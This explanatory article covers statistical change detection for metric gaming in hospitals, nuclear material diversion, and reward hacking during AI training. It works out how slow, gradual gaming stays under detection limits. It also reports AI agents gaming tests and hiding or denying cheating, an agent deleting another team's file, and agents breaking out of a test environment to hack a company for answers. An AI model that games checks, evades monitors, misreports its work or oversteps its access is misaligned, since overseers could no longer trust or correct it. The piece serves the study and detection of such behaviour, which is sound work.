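The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single week looks extreme. Factories have used charts based on this rule since the 1920s and 1930s. If the hospital's overseers accept one false alarm per 1,000 weeks, they must set the limit at about 17.4 points. A 2-point shift would then take about 208 weeks to trigger an alarm. The rule is slow because it uses only one week's data at a time and ignores evidence from earlier weeks.

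The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM. Each week, the overseers take the difference, subtract the baseline (5 points) and subtract half of the shift they want to catch (1 point). They add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it would go negative:

total = max(0, previous total + difference − 5 − 1)

| Week | Difference | Difference − 6 | Running total |
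|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | +1 | 5 |
| 7 | 12 | +6 | 11 |

Before onset, the weekly amount averages −1, so the total keeps falling and being reset to zero. After onset, the weekly amount averages +1 and the total climbs. Without the reset, years of honest reporting would push the total far below zero, and later gaming could go unnoticed while the total climbed back.

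The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a safe choice is

threshold = log(mean time between false alarms) × variance / shift

where log is the natural logarithm. For one false alarm per 1,000 weeks, this gives 6.9 × 16 / 2, or about 55 points. At 1 point a week, the total takes about 55 weeks to get there.

### The delay formula

The same reasoning works for any kind of reading:

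delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) / information per period

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the reason in terms of evidence. Each reading after onset supplies a certain amount on average, and the false-alarm limit fixes how much must accumulate before an alarm. For a shift in normally distributed readings, the amount is

information per period = shift² / (2 × variance)

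which is 4/32, or 0.125, for the hospital. Some signals are much stronger. That study watches for the moment when a language model starts making things up, and estimates about 3.5 units of information per token (a short piece of text). At that rate, a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 tokens would allow detection in about two tokens.

When false alarms are rare, no test can detect a change much faster than the formula predicts. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved this in 1971 for the worst case over all possible onsets and earlier readings. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that Page's test is exactly optimal by that standard.

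The formula is only approximate for an ordinary limit such as one false alarm per 1,000 weeks. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) study more detailed approximations and prove that they become exact as shifts get smaller and false alarms rarer. Under these approximations, a threshold of 55 points would cause a false alarm only about once in 8,000 weeks, so the overseers can lower the threshold and still meet their limit. The last column of the table shows the resulting delays.

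| Surveys each week | Worth in independent surveys | Delay in weeks, simple formula | Delay in weeks, closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 55 | 31 |
| Four, independent | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.6 | 35 | 22 |
| Any number, errors correlated at 0.5 | at most 2 | at least 28 | at least 18 |

The second column uses the effective number of readings explained earlier. The four surveys might share errors if one firm ran them all and its samples leaned the same way in any given week. Hiring that firm for a hundred surveys instead of four would shorten the time it takes to notice the gap by only a few weeks.

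The remaining delays in this section use the closer approximation unless the text mentions the simple formula.

Overseers can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. The hospital's delay of 31 weeks falls to 15 with one false alarm per 100 weeks and rises to 49 with one per 10,000. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making them ten times rarer adds only 16 to 18 weeks in this range. Overseers have to use the time between false alarms because, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when nobody can assign probabilities to the date of onset.

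They must also choose what size of shift to look for, though a wrong guess delays detection less than one might expect. A test tuned to a shift of 2 points takes about 135 weeks to detect a shift of 0.8 points, compared with 111 weeks for a test tuned to 0.8. Lorden also analysed a version that tries a range of shifts and uses whichever fits best.

### Reading less often

If the outside body surveys 100 patients every fourth week, the delay rises from 31 weeks to about 83. This is less than a fourfold increase because fewer readings mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so the threshold can be lower.

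Much of the loss comes from interviewing fewer people. If the surveyors interview 400 patients every fourth week, four weeks' worth at once, the delay is about 31 weeks again. The delay in noticing a small, lasting shift depends on the number of independent readings per month and hardly at all on their spacing.

The time between surveys matters more when a shift is large and sudden. If the difference jumped by 16 points, a weekly survey would probably catch it within three weeks, while the next monthly survey might be four weeks away. Frequent surveys therefore help most with the changes that are easiest to see. They can help less if neighbouring readings share errors, as they would if the surveyors kept returning to the same patients.

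### Slow gaming does more harm before the alarm

A small shift does less damage each week but lasts longer before anyone notices. If harm is proportional to the size of the gap,

harm before the alarm = shift × delay

Under the simple formula, the delay is proportional to 1/shift², so the harm, which is the shift times the delay, is proportional to 1/shift. A hospital that games half as much each week would misreport twice as many patients before it is caught.

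The closer approximation gives a more moderate result. Each point of the gap equals 10 patients a week, and each row is for a test tuned to exactly that row's shift.

| Shift | Delay in weeks | Patients misreported before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10 | 420 |
| 2 points | 31 | 620 |
| 1 point | 83 | 830 |
| 0.4 points | 243 | 970 |
| 0.1 points | 627 | 630 |

Harm grows as the shift shrinks, but only up to a point, because the test raises an alarm about once in 1,000 weeks even if nothing is wrong, which limits how long even a very small shift can continue. Ramtin and colleagues analyse an adversary who knows the false-alarm limit and chooses the shift accordingly. They prove that the total shift before the alarm grows no faster than the square root of the mean time between false alarms. For the hospital, the worst case is about 970 patients, at a shift close to 0.4 points.

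That ceiling offers little reassurance when the shift is tiny, because the alarm then comes hardly sooner than a false one would and so carries almost no information. The overseers would have to investigate every alarm thoroughly enough to find a gap of a tenth of a point, and they might not bother after investigating several false ones.

Real gaps often widen gradually. Suppose the difference grows by c standard deviations each week. The information in week i is then (c × i)²/2, which adds up to about c² × t³/6 after t weeks. Setting this equal to the required evidence gives

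t = (6 × log(mean time between false alarms) / c²)^(1/3)

If the hospital's gap widens by 0.04 points a week, c is 0.01 and the delay is about 75 weeks. By then the gap has reached 3 points and the hospital has misreported about 1,100 patients. If the gap widens half as fast, the delay is about 118 weeks and the hospital misreports 1,400 patients. Gaming the measure more slowly still lets the hospital misreport more patients before anyone notices, but the advantage is smaller than with a constant shift.

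### How much can stay hidden

An optimiser may care about the total it can get away with by a certain date. Suppose that overseers add up the differences over T weeks, after subtracting the baseline, and take m independent readings each week. If one reading has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of

σ × √(T/m)

because the variances of independent errors add up and averaging m readings divides each variance by m. Overseers who accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm set their limit at 1.645 of these standard deviations. To have a 95 per cent chance of exceeding it, the true total must be another 1.645 above the limit. The total that they would detect with that probability is therefore

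detectable total = 3.29 × σ × √(T/m)

Anything smaller has more than a 5 per cent chance of escaping. Other detection probabilities change the 3.29 but leave the rest alone.

| Period | Patients surveyed each week | Detectable total, in misreported patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 950 |
| 4 years | 100 | 1,900 |
| 1 year | 400 | 470 |
| 4 years | 400 | 950 |

Taking four times as many independent readings halves the largest gap that can stay hidden, which doubles when the period is four times as long. Four surveys whose errors correlate at 0.5 would reduce that gap by only 21 per cent compared with one survey, and no number of such surveys could reduce it by more than 29 per cent.

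Even a constant gap eventually becomes detectable, because the detectable total grows only with the square root of time. A gap of 1 point adds 10 patients a week to the sum of the gaps, which overtakes the detectable total after about 173 weeks. To stay hidden for longer, the hospital has to game less each week. In the table with 100 patients surveyed, the average gap that reaches the limit is 1.8 points over one year and 0.9 over four.

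### What the calculations assume

The overseers need to know how noisy the readings are. If the standard deviation is 20 per cent higher than they think, a test designed to give one false alarm per 1,000 weeks will give one roughly every 300 weeks. A few false alarms could lead people to ignore the next alarm, or to raise the threshold so far that the test misses real shifts.

The baseline also has to stay constant. For recent European cars, drivers' logs showed a smaller gap than fuel meters did, so a test that switched from logs to meters would have raised a false alarm. Gradual changes in measurement are worse because they look just like gradual gaming. If patients' memories of their waits slowly become less accurate, the resulting error doesn't average out over time, and the square-root limit no longer holds.

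When the baseline is only roughly known, overseers can design the test for the least favourable case. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) develops a cumulative-sum test of this kind, which generally takes longer to detect a change than a test designed for the true distributions. If the hospital's normal difference could be anything from 5 to 5.8 points, the test has to distinguish 7 from 5.8, and the delay rises from 31 weeks to about 65. Overseers also have to estimate the baseline before gaming begins. If staff were already altering records when the survey started, that level of gaming would be included in the baseline.

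Finally, the hospital must not be able to manipulate the reference. If it could choose which patients to survey, it could hold the difference at 5 points while altering as many records as it liked, and no threshold would help.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert plutonium or uranium from civilian plants to weapons. One of its methods resembles a shop's stocktaking. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, define the key quantity as the stock that the books imply minus the stock that is really there:

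missing material = opening stock + net inflow − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of material, receives 500 and ships 490, it should have 110. If it measures 109.2, then 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

At a large plant, measurement error alone can hide the loss of a lot of plutonium. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3 per cent, or 24 kilograms. For a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a loss would have to be 3.3 times that error, or about 79 kilograms. (The paper gives 92, which seems to be a mistake.) The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a significant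 quantity, roughly enough for one bomb. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants.

By the square-root rule, reducing 79 kilograms to 8 would take about 100 times as many independent measurements, and even that would not be enough if the instruments shared an error. In a simulation, Burr and colleagues assume that each measurement has a random error of 1 per cent and a systematic error of 0.5 per cent. Over 100 equal deliveries weighed on the same scale, the random error shrinks to 0.1 per cent of the total, but the systematic error stays at 0.5 per cent. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) therefore includes both kinds of error when it compares yearly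 totals with more frequent tests, and allows for uncertainty about the size of the errors.

### Sudden and gradual diversion

Drawing up a balance every month instead of every year sounds like an obvious improvement. An invented plant shows what it gains and loses. Each stocktake has an error of 3 kilograms (one standard deviation), and each month's deliveries and shipments have an error of 2. All these errors are independent. A monthly balance includes two stocktakes and one month of flows, so its error is

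√(3² + 2² + 3²) = 4.7 kilograms

A yearly balance has twelve months of flows but still only two stocktakes, which gives

√(3² + 12 × 2² + 3²) = 8.1 kilograms

The eleven stocktakes in between cancel out, because each one is the closing figure for one month and the opening figure for the next. Suppose somebody takes 20 kilograms during the year and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent yearly chance of a false alarm.

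| How the 20 kilograms disappear | Chance of detection, each month tested separately | Chance of detection, one yearly balance |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 95% | 79% |
| Evenly over twelve months | about 13% | 79% |

Monthly testing catches the sudden theft more often and up to eleven months sooner. It nearly always misses the gradual one, because the 1.7 kilograms taken each month is small compared with the error of 4.7 kilograms. Burr and colleagues also report that frequent balances improve timeliness and detect sudden losses better, but that less frequent ones detect gradual losses better.

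Inspectors with monthly figures can also test the total, but the two tests then have to share one allowance of false alarms. If each gets half, the pair has at least a 92 per cent chance of catching the sudden theft and at least a 69 per cent chance of catching the gradual one. That seems a good compromise for an inspector who doesn't know which to expect. Burr and colleagues propose a more elaborate combination, with one cumulative-sum test that restarts in each balance period and another that continues across periods. They call Page's test arguably the most versatile single choice.

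No detection procedure is best against every kind of theft. According to *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, inspectors cannot maximize both the sensitivity and the timeliness of detection. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, therefore compared Page's test with its rivals on both the expected time to detection and the chance of catching a sudden loss.

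A thief who knows the test will also adapt to it. Avenhaus and Zamir treat this as a game between an inspector and a plant operator. If the operator must fix a plan in advance and the date of detection doesn't matter, the inspector's best test uses only the cumulative total, which is the same however the operator divides up the theft. If early detection matters and the operator can abandon the plan after a suspicious balance, the equations are too complex to solve exactly, so Avenhaus and Zamir solve them numerically.

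### What frequent balances leave out

Frequent balances also tend to rely on weaker measurements. According to Burr and colleagues, the THORP reprocessing plant in England drew up approximate balances about once a day but full ones less than once a week, because it measured plutonium concentrations infrequently. Between measurements, it estimated them from the density of the solution. An insider could remove some solution and replace it with plutonium-free liquid of the same density. At a plant that handles about 50 kilograms a day, concentrations downstream could be back to normal by the next monthly check. Daily density readings would have added little protection, since the density would not have changed.

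Other frequent readings are more useful. Burr and colleagues note that a loss from an idle tank is much easier to detect than one during a transfer. Inspectors can compare two readings from the same gauge, and any constant error cancels out, just as the survey's bias did at the hospital.

Watching each part of a plant separately involves a compromise similar to watching each month separately. In Burr and colleagues' simulated plant of 13 vessels, the daily balance had an error of about 0.70 units for the whole plant and about 0.04 for the input vessel alone. A sudden loss from the input therefore stood out in that vessel's record, and a test based on the most suspicious record did best. When the simulation spread the loss over all 13 vessels, a test based on the average of the records did better.

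All of this relies on figures that come largely from the plant's operator. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that in 2015 international inspectors had no agreed way to authenticate the operator's process data. Inspectors can measure some of the material themselves, so they can test the difference between their readings and the operator's as well as the missing-material figure. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* works out the best test to use when the operator may have falsified reports. This test gives the two quantities different weights, depending on how noisy each is, and is better than simply correcting the missing-material figure by the difference.

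## Detecting reward hacking while an AI system is trained

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning usually watch its average reward, which rises whether the model gets better at the task or at satisfying a faulty check. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models to pass an incomplete set of tests. The pass rate on those tests rose to 86 per cent. The pass rate on a complete set, which did not affect the reward, peaked at 49 per cent after about 100 updates to the model and then fell to 12 per cent.

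The other standard curve is the training loss, the quantity that the training algorithm tries to reduce, and it too can look normal when something is wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in a widely used training library that corrupted the model's updates while the loss fell normally. A contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification. Gaming can be equally hard to see, because a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

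Developers therefore need a held-out measurement, such as human ratings of a random sample of answers, to notice reward hacking during training. They can then track the difference between this measurement and the reward, and the earlier formulas for detection delay apply.

### How a held-out measurement wears out

A held-out measurement becomes less independent each time somebody acts on it. Suppose a developer holds back 1,000 yes-or-no questions and uses them to test programs that answer at random. Each program should score 50 per cent, give or take 1.6 points. The developer sees only the total scores. They could keep the best program, or they could reverse the answers of every program that scored below half and then let all the programs vote on each question.

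| Programs tried | Best single program | Vote of all programs | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

None of these programs contains any knowledge of the answers, but the vote does well on the held-out questions because each total score gives a little information about the right answers and the vote combines it. The vote's lead over 50 per cent depends on the number of programs divided by the number of questions, so with four times as many questions, it would take about four times as many programs to get the same lead.

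The same thing happens, usually more slowly, when developers use a held-out score to choose between training runs or adjust the reward. Even hidden tests like SpecBench's would lose their value if developers kept selecting agents by their scores on them.

Dwork and co-authors (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, found a way to keep held-out data reliable over many more uses. The developer sees scores only through a program, which compares each model's score on ordinary data with its score on the held-out data. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised margin, the program reports only the ordinary score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they disagree, it reports the held-out score with some random noise added, and counts the disagreement towards a fixed limit. As long as the disagreements stay within that limit, the number of questions the program can answer accurately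 grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set.

This method works better as an alarm than as a guide for a long series of repairs. With a margin of about 5 points, a run that scores 52 on ordinary data and 50 on held-out data doesn't count toward the limited number of disagreements the method allows. A run that scores 86 and 12 counts as one, which is worthwhile because it reveals the problem. But developers who patch the reward, retrain and check again many times will reach the limit and need new held-out cases. The method also can't correct an error that the held-out tests share with the reward, because the two scores would then agree.

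Rewarding a system for passing a detector can weaken the detector, so the held-out measurement also has to stay out of the reward.

### A judge with a known bias

To test a detector, researchers need training runs in which they know when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to produce them. One AI judge scores each answer against a list of criteria. Another adds a bonus if the answer has a particular irrelevant feature:

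reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The clean score comes from an AI judge that has its own flaws, but here the score is used in place of the target.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In each run, the judge favoured one of four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed layout. The two tasks and four features made eight settings.

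They date onset using the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that have the favoured feature. Onset is the first step at which both smoothed signals reach set thresholds. Any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs, take the most common result and also report the range.

The two signals overlap heavily because each answer earns a bonus of either 0.5 or nothing, so the gap is half the share of all answers with the feature. Neither signal requires the clean score to stop improving, although that score did level off or fall in the six settings where hacking occurred.

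| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset, in steps (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | No hacking |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
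| Health | Fixed layout | – | No hacking |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 bad answers contain self-praise, the odds are 20/80 and 30/70. The ratio is then 0.58, close to the real figures for self-praise. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones.

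Features that accompanied good answers began to spread sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces good answers anyway, so the features that accompany them spread too. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so learning to do the task well worked against it. Within each task, the onsets follow the exact order of the ratios. The chance of this happening in both tasks at random is about 1 in 36.

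However, six onsets is a small sample, and how common a feature is at the start may also matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that two settings showed no hacking because the model rarely produced blessings in one task and the fixed layout in the other. Hacking might have appeared with longer training.

This pattern is inconvenient for anyone trying to detect hacking, because the first shortcuts to catch on are likely to spread alongside real improvement.

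After onset, most shortcuts spread quickly. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was difficult for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked for each feature directly, the model produced the layout 66 per cent of the time and each of the others at least 95 per cent. The layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 per cent of answers at every bonus size they tried, so a larger bonus did not help the model learn it faster.

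The shortcuts also reduced real performance. On a separate test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus, but only 23.7 to 27.3 after training with one. On the health test, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Training with the other two biases raised the score only to 43.2 and 44.4, less than half the gain from training without a bonus.

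Some of the hacked models' scores declined only a little on a general test graded by another AI model. Wang and colleagues suspect that this grader gives higher scores for some of the same features that the training reward did. If so, the test shares some of the training reward's error and can't reliably detect the hacking.

### Finding the onset in the training logs

Wang and colleagues then gave several detectors the logs of the six runs with hacking. The logs contained the prompts, answers, criteria and total rewards, but not the clean scores. Their own detector is an AI agent that compares early answers with late ones and forms a hypothesis about what has changed. It counts how often the suspected feature appears and narrows down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply.

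The best version of this agent estimated when hacking began in all six runs. Five of its estimates were within 16 steps of the reference. The sixth, for the run with the fixed layout, was 82 steps late, though the range of plausible onsets in that run is 142 steps wide. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in all six runs but were less accurate about when it began.

Monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs, all on the health task, and giving them the reward did not help. An answer that contains a favoured word can look normal by itself, and the evidence is the increase in how often the word appears.

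Comparing checkpoints clearly worked better, but these results do not measure detection delay. The agent could use answers from late in a run to work out what had happened at step 91, whereas developers in the middle of a run can compare the current checkpoint only with earlier ones. In two runs, the agent also named a step before the reference onset. All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not measure how often the agent would raise an alarm about a run without it.

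Each run also had a single artificial bias with a fixed bonus, whereas a real judge is likely to have several that overlap. A larger model might also find shortcuts that are harder to recognise than the use of a favoured word. CHERRL is therefore good evidence that detectors should compare answers over time, but weak evidence of how well they would work on a leading system.

### Signs that appear before hacking is common

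Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier warning by questioning their coding model at intervals during training. They showed it a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. For each program, they asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the tests and how it did so. Two other AI models graded the replies.

The model improved at these questions in stages. Its ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, followed by its ability to predict the tests at about step 47 and to explain exploits at about step 103. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as hacking in at least 25 per cent of programs at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

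They combined the three abilities into one score, the share of programs on which the model did well on all three questions. The score passed 35 per cent at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate alone. Among checkpoints where under 5 per cent of programs were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5 per cent if the score was low and 37 per cent if it was high.

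The model's written reasoning left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when asked directly. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed the same stages a few steps earlier still.

How much warning this gives depends on when hacking is said to begin. Beigi and colleagues show an example from step 40 in which the model had already found a hack that uses an object that compares as equal to anything. The score therefore rose before hacking was frequent, but not before the first hack. The pass rate on the complete tests had also started falling around step 100. A developer with those tests might have noticed the hacking just as early without questioning the model, depending on how noisy the pass rate was.

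A model can also know how to cheat without doing so. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40 per cent to 3 per cent, while its score stayed at about 73 per cent. After 80 steps they restored the faulty reward, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high score thus indicates that a model could exploit a faulty reward, and a low hack rate does not show that it has forgotten how.

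The method also requires examples of hacks to ask about. Beigi and colleagues had them because they left three known weaknesses in the tests, but they do not show that the questions would give warning of an exploit nobody had anticipated.

### Predicting the onset before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the onset of reward hacking before a training run begins. They recorded 325 runs on programming problems, each with one of two loopholes. The model could either write the function that tested its own program or store the answers to example tests that appeared in the prompt. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks, so their onsets are not directly comparable with those of Beigi and colleagues.

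Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the model's internal workings. For each problem it keeps three probabilities: that an output is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is something else, such as an ordinary failure. At each simulated step it draws a batch of outputs and updates the probabilities. In simplified form,

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The α term strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a problem. The β term adds new tendencies, including ones that spread from other problems, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on the rest. Both terms depend on the outputs in the batch, and the simulator learns that dependence from real runs.

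Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then simulated eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion parameters, 100 times each. They used only a sample of the larger model's outputs from before training.

The simulator's predictions of median onset had an average error of 11.3 per cent. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent. A hundred simulated runs can give a better prediction than five real ones because onset varies a lot by chance, and the larger number of runs averages out more of that variation.

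The initial hack rate was not enough to predict onset. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the halfway mark than one that rarely did. The number of outputs the model produces per problem also matters, because training can reinforce only what appears in a batch. If 2 per cent of the model's outputs on a problem are hacks, a batch of 16 has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 73 per cent chance. Larger batches tended to lead to earlier onset.

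A failure that was rare early in training could still spread later. When the prompt showed example tests, many early outputs were ordinary wrong programs that passed those tests, and far fewer were clear cases of stored answers. Stored answers eventually became dominant, so developers who looked only at the most common early failures could have concentrated on the wrong ones.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order in which the model saw the problems. They designed several orders by hand and picked the four that looked best in simulation. In real training, onset came 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the model wrote slightly more correct, honest programs before onset. The improvement over a random order may be smaller, because the standard orders included one that began with easy problems, which led to early onset,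 and one that put the most hackable problems first.

Nearly doubling the time to onset lets developers train longer before they have to stop, but it doesn't remove the loophole. SimHack also needs earlier runs on the same problems and a detector that can label the hacks in them, so it cannot predict an exploit that the detector misses. The labels reflect a choice to count even a correct program as a hack if the model wrote a test for it that would accept a useless program.

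### Hidden tests and AI judges as detectors

All these methods depend on a person or program deciding whether a particular output is a hack. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of making that decision. They gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where the agents could easily cheat, for instance by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. They checked hidden tests, an AI judge and a detector of edited test files against each other and against human reviewers. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

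Hidden tests can still be a good measure of the proxy-target gap. Suppose 100 programs pass the visible tests, but five contain stored answers and 15 are honest attempts with errors. Hidden tests might reject all 20, which is the right number for a developer who wants working software. For a developer who wants to know whether the model is learning to cheat, 15 of those rejections would be false alarms. An AI judge that reads the code can recognise a table of stored answers, but it may approve an honest program with a subtle mistake. A developer who needs to detect both errors and cheating should use hidden tests and an AI judge together.

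Judges do much worse when the evidence is a small part of a long record. *HackBench*, a test from Meta, contains 169 records of AI agents doing research tasks. In 41 of them the cheating is real, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted it. The news report *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) says the records average 264 commands, typically with only one that involves cheating. The AI judge has to identify that command. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false accusations, and most of the others scored below 53. The task is harder than EvilGenie's because a judge can be right that an agent cheated and still pick the wrong command.

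Asking the model whether it cheated is even less reliable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), reading the models' written reasoning also missed some cases, and AISI had people check the runs before it published any results on the models' abilities.

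*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks and automatically records whether an agent uses them, so detection doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. The count of hacks is reliable for the planted loopholes but could miss an agent's use of others.

### How often current models cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file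 that another team was still using.

The rates in the table come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
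| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the large differences are good evidence that some cheat much less than others in situations like these. The two models with the lowest rates are OpenAI models released in November 2026, so newer systems need not cheat frequently.

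Rates from different tests are much harder to compare. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found attempted cheating in 7.8 per cent of runs by Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1 per cent by GPT-5.4, with the other three models in between. It counted actions such as searching the internet for a published solution or attacking systems outside the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 there, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's scenarios. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 is more honest, because the tests offered different opportunities to cheat.

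An average can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8 per cent. Users whose work resembled that scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests.

A measured rate also depends on the detector. Ignoring false accusations,

measured rate = true rate × share of cheating that the detector catches

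A model that cheats more often can have a lower measured rate of cheating if it gets caught less often. For example, a model that cheats in 10 per cent of runs and gets caught 40 per cent of the time has a measured rate of 4 per cent, while one that cheats in 5 per cent of runs and always gets caught has a rate of 5 per cent. More capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), so their cheating may be harder to detect. There is no evidence that concealment explains the low rates in the table, but the rates alone cannot rule it out.

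A rate also doesn't measure how serious the cheating is, and one serious case can matter more than many small shortcuts. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. But it publishes a score for each model, which developers can use to decide what to change. A few scores a year reveal very little. A developer who could submit hundreds of versions would be in the same position as the one with the random programs, who scored 79 per cent without seeing a question.
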